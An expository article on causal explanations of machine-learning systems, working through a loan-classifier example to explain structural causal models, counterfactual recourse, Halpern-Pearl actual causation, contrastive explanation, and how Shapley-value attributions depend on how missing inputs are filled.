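# Causal Models as Explanations of Machine-Learning Systems

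## What a causal explanation of a learned system is

A machine-learning system, or learned system, is a program whose behaviour comes from data rather than hand-written rules. Banks use such systems to score loan applicants, and hospitals use them to estimate a patient's risk. Most are too large for anyone to read line by line, so the field of explainable AI develops methods for explaining what they do. Some of these methods use causal models. A causal model specifies which variables influence which others and what would happen if someone changed one of them. It can be used to explain why a system produced a particular result by identifying something that, if changed, would have changed that result.

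Causal modelling is much older than machine learning. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* traces it to the statistics of the 1920s, especially the work of the American biologist Sewall Wright, with later contributions from computer science, econometrics, epidemiology and philosophy. Besides describing data, a causal model must predict the effects of interventions and determine what would have happened had things been different.

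### A loan application

Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera (2020) give a simple example in *Algorithmic Recourse*. An applicant earns $75,000 a year and has $25,000 in the bank. A classifier, a program that sorts cases into classes, computes salary + 5 × balance and approves the loan if the sum is at least 225,000. This applicant's sum is 75,000 + 125,000 = 200,000, so the bank refuses the loan.

Salary and balance are connected, because people in the example save three tenths of what they earn:

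balance = 0.3 × salary + personal term

The personal term covers everything else that affects a balance, such as thrift, an inheritance or a broken boiler. For this applicant it is 25,000 − 22,500 = 2,500. This kind of equation is called a structural equation. It gives a variable's value from its direct causes and a noise term, which here is the personal term. Unlike an equation in algebra, it has a direction, so a higher salary raises the balance, but adding money to the account does not raise the salary.

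A causal graph shows the same connections without the numbers. It is a diagram of variables, with an arrow from each direct cause to its effect and no loops. In the loan graph, arrows run from salary to balance, from salary to the decision, and from balance to the decision. The graph and an equation for each variable together make up a structural causal model.

Such a model is mainly useful for distinguishing observation from intervention. In an example from the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, a passer-by who sees the lights on in a house infers that someone is home, but a person who switches the lights on does not. The same distinction applies to the loan. Suppose every applicant has a personal term of 2,500. A loan officer who sees a balance of $30,000 can then infer a salary of about $91,700 and a sum of about 241,700. If an aunt gives the refused applicant $5,000, the balance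 is also $30,000, but the salary is still $75,000 and the sum just reaches 225,000.

The gift is an intervention, written do(balance = 30,000). An intervention sets a variable to a value from outside and cuts it off from its usual causes. As Karimi and colleagues describe it, the fixed value replaces the variable's equation in the model, and the arrows into the variable disappear. The arrows out of it stay, so the gift still changes the decision.

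A counterfactual states what would have happened in the same case if something had been different, such as whether this applicant would have got the loan on a salary of $85,000. König, Freiesleben and Grosse-Wentrup (2022), in *Improvement-Focused Causal Recourse (ICR)*, answer such questions in the standard three steps, by inferring the noise terms from the facts of the case, making the change, and running the equations forward. This applicant's personal term is 2,500, as before. With the salary set to $85,000, the balance becomes 25,500 + 2,500 = $28,000 and the sum is 85,000 + 140,000 = 225,000, so the bank would grant the loan. For an applicant whose personal term is zero, the same salary gives a balance of $25,500 and a sum of 212,500, and the bank would refuse. The same counterfactual question can therefore have different answers for two people on the same salary, and an average over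 the population would hide the difference.

Most errors in reading correlation as causation come from two patterns in the graph. One is a confounder, a common cause of two variables that makes them correlate even if neither affects the other. If salary also affects the credit limit that a card company offers, credit limits and bank balances will rise and fall together, but raising the limit won't add money to the account. When one variable does affect the other, as balance affects the loan decision, a common cause can make the effect look larger than it is.

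A collider is a common effect of two variables, and holding it fixed creates a correlation between them. Balance is a collider of salary and the personal term. Even if thrift is unrelated to pay, the two will look related among applicants who all have exactly $25,000 in the bank. Someone earning $75,000 has a personal term of 2,500, while someone earning $60,000 must have one of 7,000, so lower pay seems to go with greater thrift. The same problem arises when banks keep records only of the people they approved. Approval is a common effect of salary and balance, so the records understate the correlation between the two among all applicants.

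### Four things a graph can describe

Researchers in this field draw causal graphs of at least four different things, and the word "cause" changes its meaning with each of them.

The simplest causal graph describes the computation that leads from inputs to output. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, treat an algorithm's inputs as causes of its output, and they stress that this implies nothing about causes in the world outside the computer. They therefore distinguish a person's true features from the numbers entered into the program. If someone types 100,000 into the salary box and leaves 25,000 in the balance box, the sum is 225,000 and the classifier approves, whether or not such a person exists. This graph needs no research, because every input has an arrow to the output by construction, and anyone with access to the program can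 test any combination of values.

A different kind of graph describes the world that produced the data. *Algorithmic recourse under imperfect causal knowledge* (2020) contrasts the common view of features as inputs that one can change independently with a view in which a causal model links them. In the loan example, the difference is the arrow from salary to balance. The applicant needs a salary of $100,000 to reach the threshold if only the salary on the form changes, but $85,000 is enough after an actual raise, because the extra pay also increases savings. Both figures are correct answers to different questions. The second is harder to obtain because the arrow from salary to balance is not in the classifier's code. Someone who knows the subject has to draw it, or an algorithm has to estimate it from data, which is called causal discovery. For their exact calculations, Karimi and colleagues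 assume a complete set of equations and no hidden confounders, and few real lenders could guarantee either.

Explaining a system that acts requires a causal graph of its environment. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Through a Causal Lens* (Madumal, Miller and colleagues, 2020) studies agents that learn by trial, error and reward. One agent played a simplified version of the strategy game StarCraft II, with four actions and nine state variables. The graph connects quantities in the game, such as the number of supply depots and the number of destroyed units, and each arrow corresponds to an action. The researchers took the arrows as given and fitted the equations to the agent's experience during training. If a player asks why the agent built supply depots rather than barracks, the method compares the one depot the agent had with the three it would ideally have had before building barracks.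 The resulting explanation is that more depots were desirable, given the goal of destroying more units and buildings.

That graph doesn't describe how the agent's network picks a move. The explanation depends on the assumption that the agent chooses actions for their effects in the game. This is plausible for a well-trained agent but may be wrong for one that has learned odd habits, and the explanation would sound just as sensible in that case.

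The variables can also be parts of the network itself. The survey *Causal Interpretability for Machine Learning* (Moraffah, Karami et al., 2020) covers causal questions about what a system would have decided with different components, as well as with different inputs. If the loan classifier were a neural network, a researcher might suspect that one group of its units tracks how thrifty an applicant is. They could test this by setting those units to another value and seeing whether the decision changes. Researchers can change units directly and as often as they like, whereas they can't do this with people's salaries. Choosing the variables is difficult, because a large network contains far too many numbers for a graph with a node for each, and any grouping of them into named parts is itself a hypothesis.

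### Causes of the output and causes of the outcome

A bank uses salary + 5 × balance to predict who will repay a loan. The system's output is the decision, and the outcome it is meant to predict is repayment. A cause of the output is an input or internal part of the system that would change the output if it were changed, while a cause of the outcome is anything that would change the real-world outcome if it were changed.

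A change in an applicant's circumstances can affect the classifier's decision and the chance of repayment differently. Suppose the refused applicant borrows $5,000 from a cousin the day before applying again. The balance is now $30,000, the sum is 225,000 and the bank approves the loan. The applicant is no more likely to repay than before, and perhaps less likely, because the cousin must be repaid too. Suppose instead that the applicant's temporary job becomes permanent at the same salary. Repayment becomes more likely, but the decision stays the same because the classifier has no input for job security.

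*The Role of Causality in Algorithmic Recourse* (Avasarala, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) gives a case closer to real lending, in which people can raise their credit score by opening dummy credit card accounts, which does nothing for their ability to repay. In the paper's model, every action has two effects, one on the features the classifier uses and one on the person's true qualifications. An action counts as gaming when it improves the prediction without improving the qualifications. If many people act this way, the old link between features and repayment weakens, predictions get worse, and the lender has to retrain the classifier. Advice that worked under the old classifier may then stop working.

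Leaving such features out of a classifier can make it less accurate, as an example from König and colleagues shows. They imagine a hospital that lets in visitors without a recent test only if a model predicts that they are free of Covid. The model's inputs include symptoms. An infected visitor who takes cough drops may change the prediction but will still be infected. Infection causes the symptoms, though a reader who saw "symptoms" in a list of reasons for the prediction might guess the reverse. Symptoms can be highly predictive because infection causes them, and a model that relied on them less might predict less well. Accurate prediction needs variables that correlate with the outcome, whether or not they cause it.

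The kind of cause an explanation should give depends on what the person wants to do with it. König and colleagues distinguish contesting a decision from acting to change one's situation. A loan applicant who suspects that the bank uses an unfair rule needs to know the causes of the model's output, including any that have no bearing on repayment. If the applicant instead wants to become a better risk, the explanation should give the causes of the outcome, repayment. König and colleagues argue that advice on how to reverse a decision, called recourse, should aim to improve the outcome. This seems right when the applicant also wants that outcome, as loan applicants usually do. König and colleagues allow that gaming the predictor may be justified when it does something morally questionable.

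### Feature attribution

The most common explanations of learned systems are feature attributions rather than causal graphs. A feature attribution gives each input of a model a number for its contribution to a prediction. One well-known method, LIME, makes many slightly altered copies of a case, records the system's predictions for them, and fits a simple model that holds near the original case. Another, SHAP, uses Shapley values, which are each input's average contribution over all orders in which the inputs could be revealed. In the loan example, suppose the baseline is an average applicant with a salary of $60,000 and a balance of $18,000, whose sum is 150,000. The refused applicant's sum is 50,000 higher. The attribution gives 15,000 of this to salary and 35,000 to balance, and the order makes no difference for a plain sum like this one. This is a fair account of the computation, but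 the division is different in the graph of the world. There, $4,500 of the extra $7,000 in the bank is due to the higher salary, so salary accounts for 37,500 of the difference and the personal term for the other 12,500. A reader who used the attribution as a guide to what matters in life would therefore underestimate the importance of salary.

### Why causal explanations might suit people

Many researchers expect people to find causal explanations easier to use than lists of numbers, mostly for reasons that come from psychology and philosophy. In *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, Miller (2017) surveyed more than 250 publications on how people explain things to one another and complained that most work on explainable AI relied on researchers' own intuitions about what makes an explanation good.

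According to Miller, people almost always want a contrastive explanation, which answers "why this and not that?" by citing only what differs between the two cases. Miller's example is a program that sorts pictures of small creatures. To explain why it labelled a picture a spider instead of a beetle, it is enough to say that the creature has eight legs and a beetle has six, without mentioning eyes, wings or stingers. Similarly, a loan applicant might ask why the bank refused them but approved a colleague on the same salary with $30,000 saved. Salary is a cause of both decisions, but the answer cites only the difference in savings because the salaries are the same.

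People also rarely expect the complete cause of an event, and they tend to pick out what was abnormal. They say the space shuttle Challenger exploded because of faulty seals, although the oxygen in the atmosphere was just as necessary. They want causes more than statistics. A student who asks why they got only 50 per cent on an exam will not be satisfied to hear that most of the class scored about the same.

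People also tend to prefer simple explanations. In one experiment that Miller describes, participants read about a woman with weight gain, fatigue and nausea. They preferred a single explanation, pregnancy, to a combination of three separate causes. In later experiments, many people still chose the simpler explanation even when the disease rates they were given made the combination more probable, though the preference was weaker.

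There is also evidence that people already think with something like causal models. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science describes a barn in which a small fire starts and a sprinkler puts it out. When people consider whether the barn would have burned down if the sprinkler had failed, they imagine the same fire without the sprinkler, as a structural causal model prescribes. They do not conclude that there was no fire, although someone who merely observed that the sprinkler was off might.

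This is a reasonable case for showing people causal graphs, but a weaker one than it may seem, because a full graph is neither selective nor contrastive. Miller firmly distinguishes explanation from causal attribution, which includes extracting a causal chain and displaying it. For most AI models, Miller considers it unreasonable to expect lay users, without training in machine learning or causal inference, to interpret the chain, however it is presented. On this view, a person or another program still has to work out which contrast the user has in mind and choose from the causal model the one or two causes that explain it.

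People strongly prefer simple explanations for physical systems, but much less so for social ones, and for some everyday questions they rate an explanation with several causes above one with a single cause. The explanations people like are also not always the ones that teach them most. Miller reports a study of a song recommender in which explanations that were both accurate and complete gave users the best understanding of the system, but required more effort.

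People also bring their own causal beliefs to an explanation. A bank may correctly tell an applicant that it denied the loan because their balance was too low. The applicant may still not be convinced if they know someone with less money who got a loan. Experiments on reasoning show more generally that people draw fewer conclusions from a stated cause once they think of a background condition that may have been missing, or of another cause that could have produced the same effect.

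### What different kinds of evidence can settle

Both mathematical analysis and empirical evidence are needed to judge whether causal explanations deliver what this research promises. Formal analysis derives what must follow from an assumed structural causal model. For example, it can establish whether a method ever gives credit to an input that the system ignores, or whether an action is certain to reverse a decision. These conclusions hold only if the assumed model is right, which cannot be established by proof.

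Computational tests measure fidelity, which is how well an explanation matches what the system does, including under intervention. They work best when researchers built the system or the data themselves and so know the true answer. Madumal and colleagues ran such a test in six simulated environments, using their fitted equations to predict the agent's next action. They reasoned that a model unable to do this would not be useful to a person either, but a computational test cannot show whether a model that passes would be useful.

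That requires controlled experiments, in which one group sees the explanation and another sees a different one or none. Madumal and colleagues ran one with 120 participants alongside their computational test. A common measure is task prediction, in which people predict what the system will do next or in a new case. Mueller, Hoffman and colleagues (2019), in *Explanation in Human-AI Systems*, a review for the US Department of Defense's research agency, considered such tasks, combined with interviews, a promising way to find out how people think the system works. Asking people whether they understand is less reliable, because most people overestimate their understanding of a mechanism until they have to explain it. Other experiments measure the quality of people's own decisions, which can get worse even as their predictions of the system improve.

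Finally, in small interface studies, researchers watch a few people use a tool that displays a causal graph. These studies are useful for finding where a reader gets stuck or misinterprets an arrow, but they have too few participants to show how common the mistake is or whether a bar chart would have worked as well.

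## Formal analysis: how an explanation is derived from a structural model

People use structural causal models to answer three main kinds of question, each of which needs its own calculation. The answer to "what if?" is a counterfactual, the answer to "why?" is a cause of something that has already happened, and the answer to "why not?" is a difference between the actual case and another. Most formal work takes the model as given and derives the answers from it.

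### Answering "what if?"

The three steps for calculating a counterfactual come from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, who developed much of this theory, and they can cover every possible salary at once. In the loan example, abduction infers the refused applicant's personal term of 2,500 from the facts. Action sets the salary to s, whatever its usual causes. Prediction then recomputes the balance B and the sum:

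B = 0.3 × s + 2,500

s + 5 × B = 2.5 × s + 12,500

The sum reaches the bank's threshold of 225,000 at a salary of $85,000, because each extra dollar of salary adds 2.5 to the sum, 1 directly and 1.5 through savings. If only the salary figure on the form changed, each extra dollar would add 1, and the figure would have to reach $100,000.

Karimi and colleagues also give a shortcut for equations in which the noise term is added on. The new value of a variable is its old value plus the change in what its causes contribute. At a salary of $85,000, the balance is 25,000 + 25,500 − 22,500 = 28,000. Both the shortcut and the three steps require the facts of the case to determine the noise terms exactly. They do for a bank balance, but usually not for a yes-or-no variable such as whether a customer missed a payment, because many different circumstances can produce the same "no". The model then gives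 a probability instead of a single answer.

Deriving an explanation also requires deciding what kind of intervention an action is. Writing do(B = 28,000) stops the balance from depending on the salary, but an applicant who receives a gift of money does not stop saving. Karimi and colleagues treat such a gift as an additive intervention, which keeps the arrow from salary to balance and adds an amount to the balance. Suppose the applicant gets a $4,000 raise and a $3,000 gift. With an additive intervention, the balance is 25,000 + 1,200 + 3,000 = $29,200, the sum is exactly 225,000, and the bank approves. If the calculation instead fixes the balance at $28,000, the sum is 219,000 and the bank refuses. The right choice depends on how the action works in the world, which the equations don't specify.

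### From counterfactuals to advice

Many programs explain a refusal by searching for the set of inputs most similar to the applicant's that the classifier would have approved. The result, a nearest counterfactual explanation, describes the situation the applicant would need to be in, but it can't always be used as a list of things to do. Karimi and colleagues showed that changing only the inputs that the explanation changes will in general produce that situation only if those inputs have no effect on any other input.

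In the loan example, balance passes this test but salary does not. An applicant who took "earn $100,000" as advice would end up with a balance of $32,500 and a sum of 262,500, far more than the bank requires. They would get the loan, but a salary $15,000 lower would have been enough.

In other cases the advice fails completely. Karimi and colleagues imagine a farming team choosing where to put its rice paddy to get a better harvest. A counterfactual explanation might recommend higher ground with everything else unchanged. But if the temperature drops by 1°C for every 100 metres of altitude, no higher site has the same temperature, and the move may not improve the predicted harvest at all. Similarly, in the loan example, if better-paid jobs were all in expensive cities and every extra dollar of salary reduced the balance by 20 cents, a raise would leave the sum unchanged.

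Karimi and colleagues therefore search for the set of interventions that reverses the decision with the least effort, using the model to calculate the consequences. They prove that this never takes more effort than acting on the nearest counterfactual, because the search covers every feasible action, including that one. They measured the difference on a German credit dataset. For a 32-year-old man borrowing $1,938, whom a classifier had rated risky, the nearest counterfactual was to be 38. The causal method recommended waiting one year and borrowing $800 less, which according to the model would also shorten the repayment period. By the method's measure, this took 42 per cent less effort. Over 50 rejected people, acting on the nearest counterfactual took on average 39 per cent more effort with one type of classifier and 65 per cent more with another.

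These figures hold only if the graph is right, since the researchers drew it themselves and fitted its equations to the data. They also depend heavily on how cost is defined, here as the size of a change divided by the range of the variable. By that measure, a $10,000 raise is about half as costly as an extra $5,000 in the bank, because salaries in the example vary more widely than balances. Many people would find the $5,000 easier to get. The causal graph cannot supply information about which actions are open to a particular person or how hard they are. *From Universal to Individualized Actionability* (2026) addresses the problem of fitting recourse to the individual.

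### Saying what must stay the same

An explanation can also mislead by leaving out a condition, as *Causal Explanations and XAI* (Beckers, 2022) shows by adapting the loan example. In this version the personal term is an initial deposit, and customers with more than a million in savings take out a safety deposit box. Everyone with a box gets a loan, so a model trained to predict approvals might learn that a box guarantees one. "This customer has a box" would then correctly explain the prediction, but renting a box would not get anyone a loan, because the box would cause the model's prediction and not the bank's decision.

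Suppose an applicant has an income of $50,000 and a deposit of $25,000. Their savings are $40,000, the sum is 250,000, and the bank would approve. If the bank tells them that their income and deposit are enough, they may decide they don't need such high savings and spend $20,000. The sum then falls to 150,000, and the bank refuses. Beckers thinks they would have every right to be upset.

One remedy is to cite only facts that guarantee the result whatever happens to the other variables. Savings of $45,001 meet this standard, because five times that figure already exceeds the threshold. But the standard is so strict that it excludes income and deposit, although both are causes of the approval. Beckers proposes keeping them and adding a list of variables that nobody may interfere with. The bank would then say that the income and deposit are enough as long as the applicant doesn't change the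 savings. This seems clearly better for anyone who has to act on an explanation, and it adds only one clause. Beckers also shows that these distinctions disappear if the inputs don't affect each other, as many methods assume for convenience.

### Answering "why?"

The usual test for a cause, in law and in ordinary life, is the but-for test, which asks whether the event would have happened without it. *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (Halpern, 2015) uses a well-known case in which this test fails. Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock gets there first and shatters it, but Billy's aim was perfect too, so the bottle would have shattered even without her throw. By the but-for test, her throw was therefore not a cause.

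Halpern and Pearl published a definition of an actual cause, meaning a cause of one particular event, in 2001 and revised it in 2005. Halpern's 2015 version is simpler. Take a model M, with noise values u, and an event φ that needs explaining. The fact X = x is an actual cause of φ if it meets three conditions:

- X = x and φ both happened.
- There is another value x′, and a set of variables W whose actual values are w, such that (M, u) ⊨ [X ← x′, W ← w] ¬φ. In words, φ would not have happened if X had been x′ while the variables in W stayed as they actually were.
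- X contains nothing superfluous. Otherwise, if dropping a match caused a fire, dropping a match and sneezing would count as a cause too.

The second condition is the but-for test, except that some facts may be held fixed. In the bottle case, the model must include variables for whether each rock was thrown and whether each one hit. Billy's rock did not hit the bottle. If that fact is held fixed and Suzy does not throw, the bottle survives, so her throw was a cause. Holding facts fixed cannot give the same result for Billy. A bank's system would have the same structure if its fraud filter rejected an application before the credit model ran, and the credit model would have rejected it too.

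The 2015 definition gives a less familiar answer when there are two sufficient causes. In one of Halpern's examples, lightning strikes a forest and an arsonist drops a match, and either alone would have burned it down. Under the older definitions each event is a cause, but under the 2015 definition the cause is the pair, and each event is only part of it, because both would have to change to prevent the fire. Similarly, suppose a bank refuses anyone who has less than $30,000 or has moved house in the past year, and an applicant fails on both counts. Calling the low balance "a cause" is defensible, but an applicant told only that would save up to $30,000 and be refused again.

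The choice of variables also affects the answer. If the model leaves out whether each rock hit, Suzy and Billy become interchangeable, so the definition no longer singles out Suzy as the cause. Halpern regards this as reasonable, since including a variable shows that the modeller cares about it. He also accepts that no one can convincingly prove a definition of causation right, and can at most show that it is useful.

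### What the listener already knows

A cause does not explain much to someone who already knows about it. Halpern and Pearl (2008), in *Causes and Explanations*, build this into their definition of an explanation. They represent what a listener knows as a set K, which contains every situation that the listener considers possible. The fact X = x explains φ to this listener under four conditions:

- φ is true in every situation in K, so the listener accepts that it happened.
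- In every situation in K where X = x is true, it is enough to cause φ.
- No smaller set of facts would do.
- X = x is true in some of the situations in K and false in others, so the listener learns something from it.

Their example is Mr Johansson, who has lung cancer after years of working in asbestos manufacturing. His job explains the cancer to someone who knows that asbestos causes it, but someone who already knows about his job needs to be told that asbestos causes cancer. In the second case, the explanation is part of the causal model itself. Loan applicants are usually in this second position because they know their own salary and balance but not the bank's rule. Telling them that their balance is $25,000 explains nothing, while telling them that each dollar in the bank counts five times as much as a dollar of salary might explain a great deal. An auditor who has read the rule but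 never seen the application needs to know the applicant's salary and balance instead.

Ordinary explanations often fail to meet these strict conditions. Suppose someone explains Victoria's tan by saying that she has been to the Canary Islands. If it might have been cloudy there, and she might have used a tanning salon, the holiday is not a full explanation. Halpern and Pearl call it a partial explanation and measure its goodness by the probability that the holiday does explain the tan. If the listener thinks there is a 90 per cent chance that it was sunny, the goodness is 0.9.

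This definition would be difficult to use in a real system because the program would need a description of K. A doctor can ask a patient what they already know, but a bank that writes to thousands of applicants generally has no record of what each believes about credit scoring and has to guess.

### Answering "why not?"

A contrastive question reveals some of this information because it shows what the person expected. *Contrastive Explanation* (Miller, 2018) extends Halpern and Pearl's definitions to such questions. In "why P rather than Q?", P happened and Q did not. For example, a refused loan applicant might ask why the bank refused the loan rather than approving it. In "why P here but Q there?", both happened, in different cases, as when the applicant asks why the bank refused them but approved a colleague.

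For both questions, Miller defines the cause as a pair of settings of the same variables, ⟨X = x, X = y⟩. The setting X = x is at least part of an actual cause of P, and X = y is at least part of a cause of Q. No value may appear in both settings, and the pair must include every variable that differs in this way. If Miller's picture-sorting program labels a creature a bee rather than a fly, the pair excludes the legs and eyes because they are the same for both. It includes the stinger, which only the bee has, and the number of wings, which is four for the bee and two for the fly. An explanation then needs to cite only the differences the person doesn't already know.

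The answer can also be a difference between two models. Suppose a bank approved our applicant last year, when its threshold was 200,000, but refuses the applicant this year, with the same salary and balance, because the threshold has risen to 225,000. The input values have not changed, so they cannot explain the difference. Miller's definition allows the explanation to cite the changed equation instead.

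Contrast is most useful when the alternative is specific. A fly has one set of features in the table, but an applicant can qualify for a loan in many ways. The answer to "Why not approved?" could be $30,000 in the bank, a salary of $85,000, or many combinations in between. Asking why a particular colleague was approved and the applicant was not limits the answer to differences between the two people. There may still be several differences, and the definition does not rank them.

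Miller's account also depends on Halpern and Pearl's. *Modifications of the Miller definition of contrastive (counterfactual) explanations* (2023) shows that Miller's conditions for an explanation correspond one to one with Halpern and Pearl's, with pairs of events in place of single events. Disputes about what counts as an actual cause therefore also affect contrastive explanations.

### Turning a graph into a sentence

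The definitions so far specify what a correct answer would be, but a user needs that answer written as a sentence. *Causal Explanations of Structural Causal Models* (Zečević, Dhami and colleagues, 2021) introduces a method called Structural Causal Explanations that generates the sentence automatically. It answers questions about why a value is above or below average.

Their example is a patient called Hans, who is 93 and less mobile than average. In the model, age affects diet and health, diet affects health, and health affects mobility. The method starts at mobility and moves backwards along the arrows. Hans's health is poor, and poor health reduces mobility, so health goes into the explanation with the word "because". The method then considers the causes of health. Old age reduces health, so it also counts as a reason. Hans's diet is better than average and should have improved his health,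 so it gets the word "although". Age has a stronger effect than diet, so the method adds the word "mostly". The resulting explanation is that Hans has poor mobility because of poor health, which is mostly due to his age, although he eats well.

The sentence from the new method is easier to follow than a list of scores, and it shows that health was the only direct cause and that diet had helped. The researchers also ran an existing attribution method on the same case. It scored age highest, diet second and health lowest, but showed neither of those facts.

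Its weakness is that it always compares the applicant with the average. The refused loan applicant's salary and balance are both higher than the average applicant's, which are $60,000 and $18,000. An explanation of the refusal would therefore put both facts after "although" and have none to put after "because". The applicant was refused for falling short of the bank's threshold, and the average is irrelevant to that.

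The explanation also depends on the graph being correct. When an algorithm estimated the graph from data, the result wrongly showed a good diet harming health, so the method produced the explanation that Hans's health was bad mostly because he ate well. The researchers present this as a benefit, since the absurd sentence exposed a mistake that might have gone unnoticed in a table of numbers. That is fair for a topic like diet, where any reader can spot the error, but a false statement about an unfamiliar topic might sound reasonable.

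Zečević and colleagues also surveyed 22 people. They gave participants the names of variables in four everyday examples and asked which ones affected which, in what direction and how strongly. They built causal graphs from the answers and used them to generate explanations, but did not ask participants whether such explanations are helpful. People's graphs fell into a few clusters and varied more as the number of variables grew. Some participants drew loops, which standard causal graphs cannot contain, for instance because treatment speeds up recovery and recovery then reduces the need for treatment. The explanations from people's graphs were closer to what the researchers expected than those from the algorithm. This comparison is not quite fair, because people could rely on a lifetime's knowledge of age and health while the algorithm had only the data. The survey is modest evidence that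 people can supply a sensible graph for familiar subjects.

### Choosing among true causes

Even a perfect model usually contains far more causes than anyone would want in an explanation. Halpern discusses an election in which one candidate beats another by 17 votes to 2. Under the older definitions, each of the 17 voters is a cause of the victory. Under the 2015 definition, any eight of them together are a cause, because eight is the smallest number who could reverse the result by switching sides. There are 24,310 such groups. Some machine-learning classifiers also work by voting, with many small decision rules as the voters. If 17 of 19 rules vote to refuse a loan, the refusal has thousands of equally correct explanations.

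A further rule is therefore needed to choose between them. In *Defaults and Normality in Causal Structures*, Halpern (2008) argues that structural equations alone are not enough even to define a cause, and adds a theory of what is normal. In one case that led to this addition, an assassin decides at the last minute not to poison someone's coffee, and a bodyguard puts in an antidote anyway. The older definitions make the antidote a cause of the victim's survival, because it would have mattered had there been poison, but most people disagree. Ranking situations by how normal they are can exclude the hypothetical poisoning. But someone has to supply the ranking, and for a loan it isn't obvious, because a balance of $25,000 may be unusually low among approved applicants but unusually high among all applicants.

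Other rules use probabilities. Pacer, Williams and colleagues (2013), in *Evaluating computational models of explanation using human judgments*, compared four of them with the explanations people prefer. In one story, aliens get a fever if they have two particular proteins. One disease produces both proteins, while another produces only one, so a third or fourth disease must supply the other for a fever to occur. Participants learned how common each disease was and then explained a case of fever. The researchers recruited 188 people and analysed responses from the 109 who finished and passed attention checks. In a second experiment, people rated explanations instead of writing them.

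The rule that selects the most probable state of all the unknown variables matched people's choices poorly in both experiments. Two other rules did better. One selects the explanation that makes the observed event most likely relative to the alternatives. The other builds an explanation from the variables whose manipulation would reveal most about the event, so it uses the model's predictions about interventions. The result shows that people often don't want the most probable account of everything. It does not show that they select explanations in a specifically causal way, because a rule without interventions also matched their choices well. The experiments used only two causal structures, and they measured which explanations people gave or liked, which may differ from the ones that would help them most.

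### What the answers take from the graph

A selection rule cannot correct a wrong model. In the loan example, the advice depends on the assumption that people save 30% of any extra pay. The table shows how the advice changes with that figure for an applicant who earns $75,000 and has $25,000 in savings.

| Share of extra pay saved | Inferred personal term | Salary needed for approval | Balance at that salary |
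|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | $25,000 | $100,000 | $25,000 |
| 10% | $17,500 | $91,667 | $26,667 |
| 30% | $2,500 | $85,000 | $28,000 |
| 50% | −$12,500 | $82,143 | $28,571 |

Every row fits the applicant's current salary and balance exactly, because the personal term absorbs whatever the equation leaves unexplained, so we can't tell from this applicant's data which row is right. Data on other applicants help, but a confounder can distort them. Suppose that in the bank's records balances rise by 30 cents for every dollar of salary, partly because careful people both earn more and save more, but that a raise itself adds only 10 cents. An applicant who follows the advice to earn $85,000 will have a balance of $26,000 and a sum of 215,000, and the bank will refuse them again.

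Karimi and colleagues consider this dependence on the true causal model the main limitation of their method, but add that methods without a causal graph have the same problem. Those methods in effect use the first row of the table, which assumes that a raise has no effect on savings, and applicants are usually not told this. *Algorithmic recourse under imperfect causal knowledge* responds with a probabilistic approach instead of a single exact answer. This conveys the uncertainty better, but the probabilities still depend on which arrows the graph contains. To find out how much of a raise people save, someone would have to observe their balances after they get one.

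## What feature attributions measure, and when they can be read causally

To calculate feature attributions with a method such as SHAP, a bank needs only the classifier and a set of past applications. It doesn't need to know how much of a raise people save, so such methods are much easier to use than a structural causal model. Whether the scores can be read causally depends on a step in the calculation that users rarely see. A score of 35,000 for balance may not mean that the balance added 35,000 to the applicant's sum, although users would naturally read it that way.

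### The choice inside the Shapley formula

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a payout among players who earned it together. In an explanation, the players are the model's inputs and the payout is its prediction. Let v(S) stand for the model's average output when only the inputs in a set S have their actual values. With n inputs, the score of input i is

φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

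The sum covers every set S that leaves out i. The second bracket is the change in output when input i joins the inputs in S, and the first is the share of all possible orders in which exactly those inputs come before i. With two inputs there are only two orders, so each score is the average of two changes:

φ₁ = ½ [v({1}) − v(∅)] + ½ [v({1, 2}) − v({2})]

Here ∅ is the empty set, with no input revealed.

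This is the only formula with the following four attractive properties. The scores add up to the gap between this prediction and the average one. An input that never changes v gets zero. Two inputs that always change v by the same amount get equal scores. If v is the sum of two parts, each score is the sum of the scores for those parts. All four properties relate the scores to v rather than to the model itself. To compute v, someone has to decide what to put in for missing inputs, because a classifier can't run with the balance box left blank.

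Marginal filling takes the missing values from past applicants in general, whatever the revealed inputs are. Conditional filling takes them only from applicants who share the revealed values. In symbols, writing f for the model:

marginal: v(S) = E[f(x_S, X_rest)]

conditional: v(S) = E[f(X) | X_S = x_S]

The refused applicant earns $75,000 and has $25,000 in the bank, while the average applicant earns $60,000 and has $18,000. If only the salary is revealed, marginal filling uses the average balance of $18,000. Conditional filling uses $22,500, the average for people on that salary. If only the balance is revealed, and each extra dollar in the bank goes with an extra dollar of salary on average among past applicants, conditional filling uses a salary of $67,000.

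| Revealed inputs | Average sum, marginal filling | Average sum, conditional filling |
|---|---|---|
| None | 150,000 | 150,000 |
| Salary | 165,000 | 187,500 |
| Balance | 185,000 | 192,000 |
| Both | 200,000 | 200,000 |

Under marginal filling, salary gets 15,000 and balance 35,000. Under conditional filling, salary gets ½ × 37,500 + ½ × 8,000 = 22,750 and balance gets 27,250, although the applicant, the classifier and the formula are the same. Sarpong and Commey (2026) note in their survey of these methods, *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, that the two versions of v agree only when the inputs are independent, which is rare in data about people.

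### An input that the program ignores

Janzing and colleagues show the effect of this choice with an extreme case. Their model has two inputs, each 0 or 1 with equal probability, and it outputs the first, so f(x₁, x₂) = x₁. In the data, x₂ always equals x₁. This would happen if a form printed the same yes-or-no question twice and a program read only the first answer.

Suppose both answers are 1. With nothing revealed, the average output is ½. Revealing x₁ raises it to 1 under either kind of filling. Revealing only x₂ also raises it to 1 under conditional filling, because everyone with x₂ = 1 has x₁ = 1 too. The unused input therefore gets

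φ₂ = ½ (1 − ½) + ½ (1 − 1) = ¼

and x₁ gets the same. Under marginal filling, x₁ still varies freely when only x₂ is revealed, so the average output stays at ½. The unused input gets

φ₂ = ½ (½ − ½) + ½ (1 − 1) = 0

and x₁ gets the whole ½.

Changing the second answer cannot change this program's output, so a score of ¼ is wrong as a measure of what the program responds to. The score makes sense only as a measure of information, since anyone who sees the second answer can work out the first.

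Janzing and colleagues argue that marginal filling is already an intervention. Typing a new value into one box leaves the others alone, so the other inputs keep their usual joint distribution, and

E[output | do(X_S = x_S)] = E[f(x_S, X_rest)]

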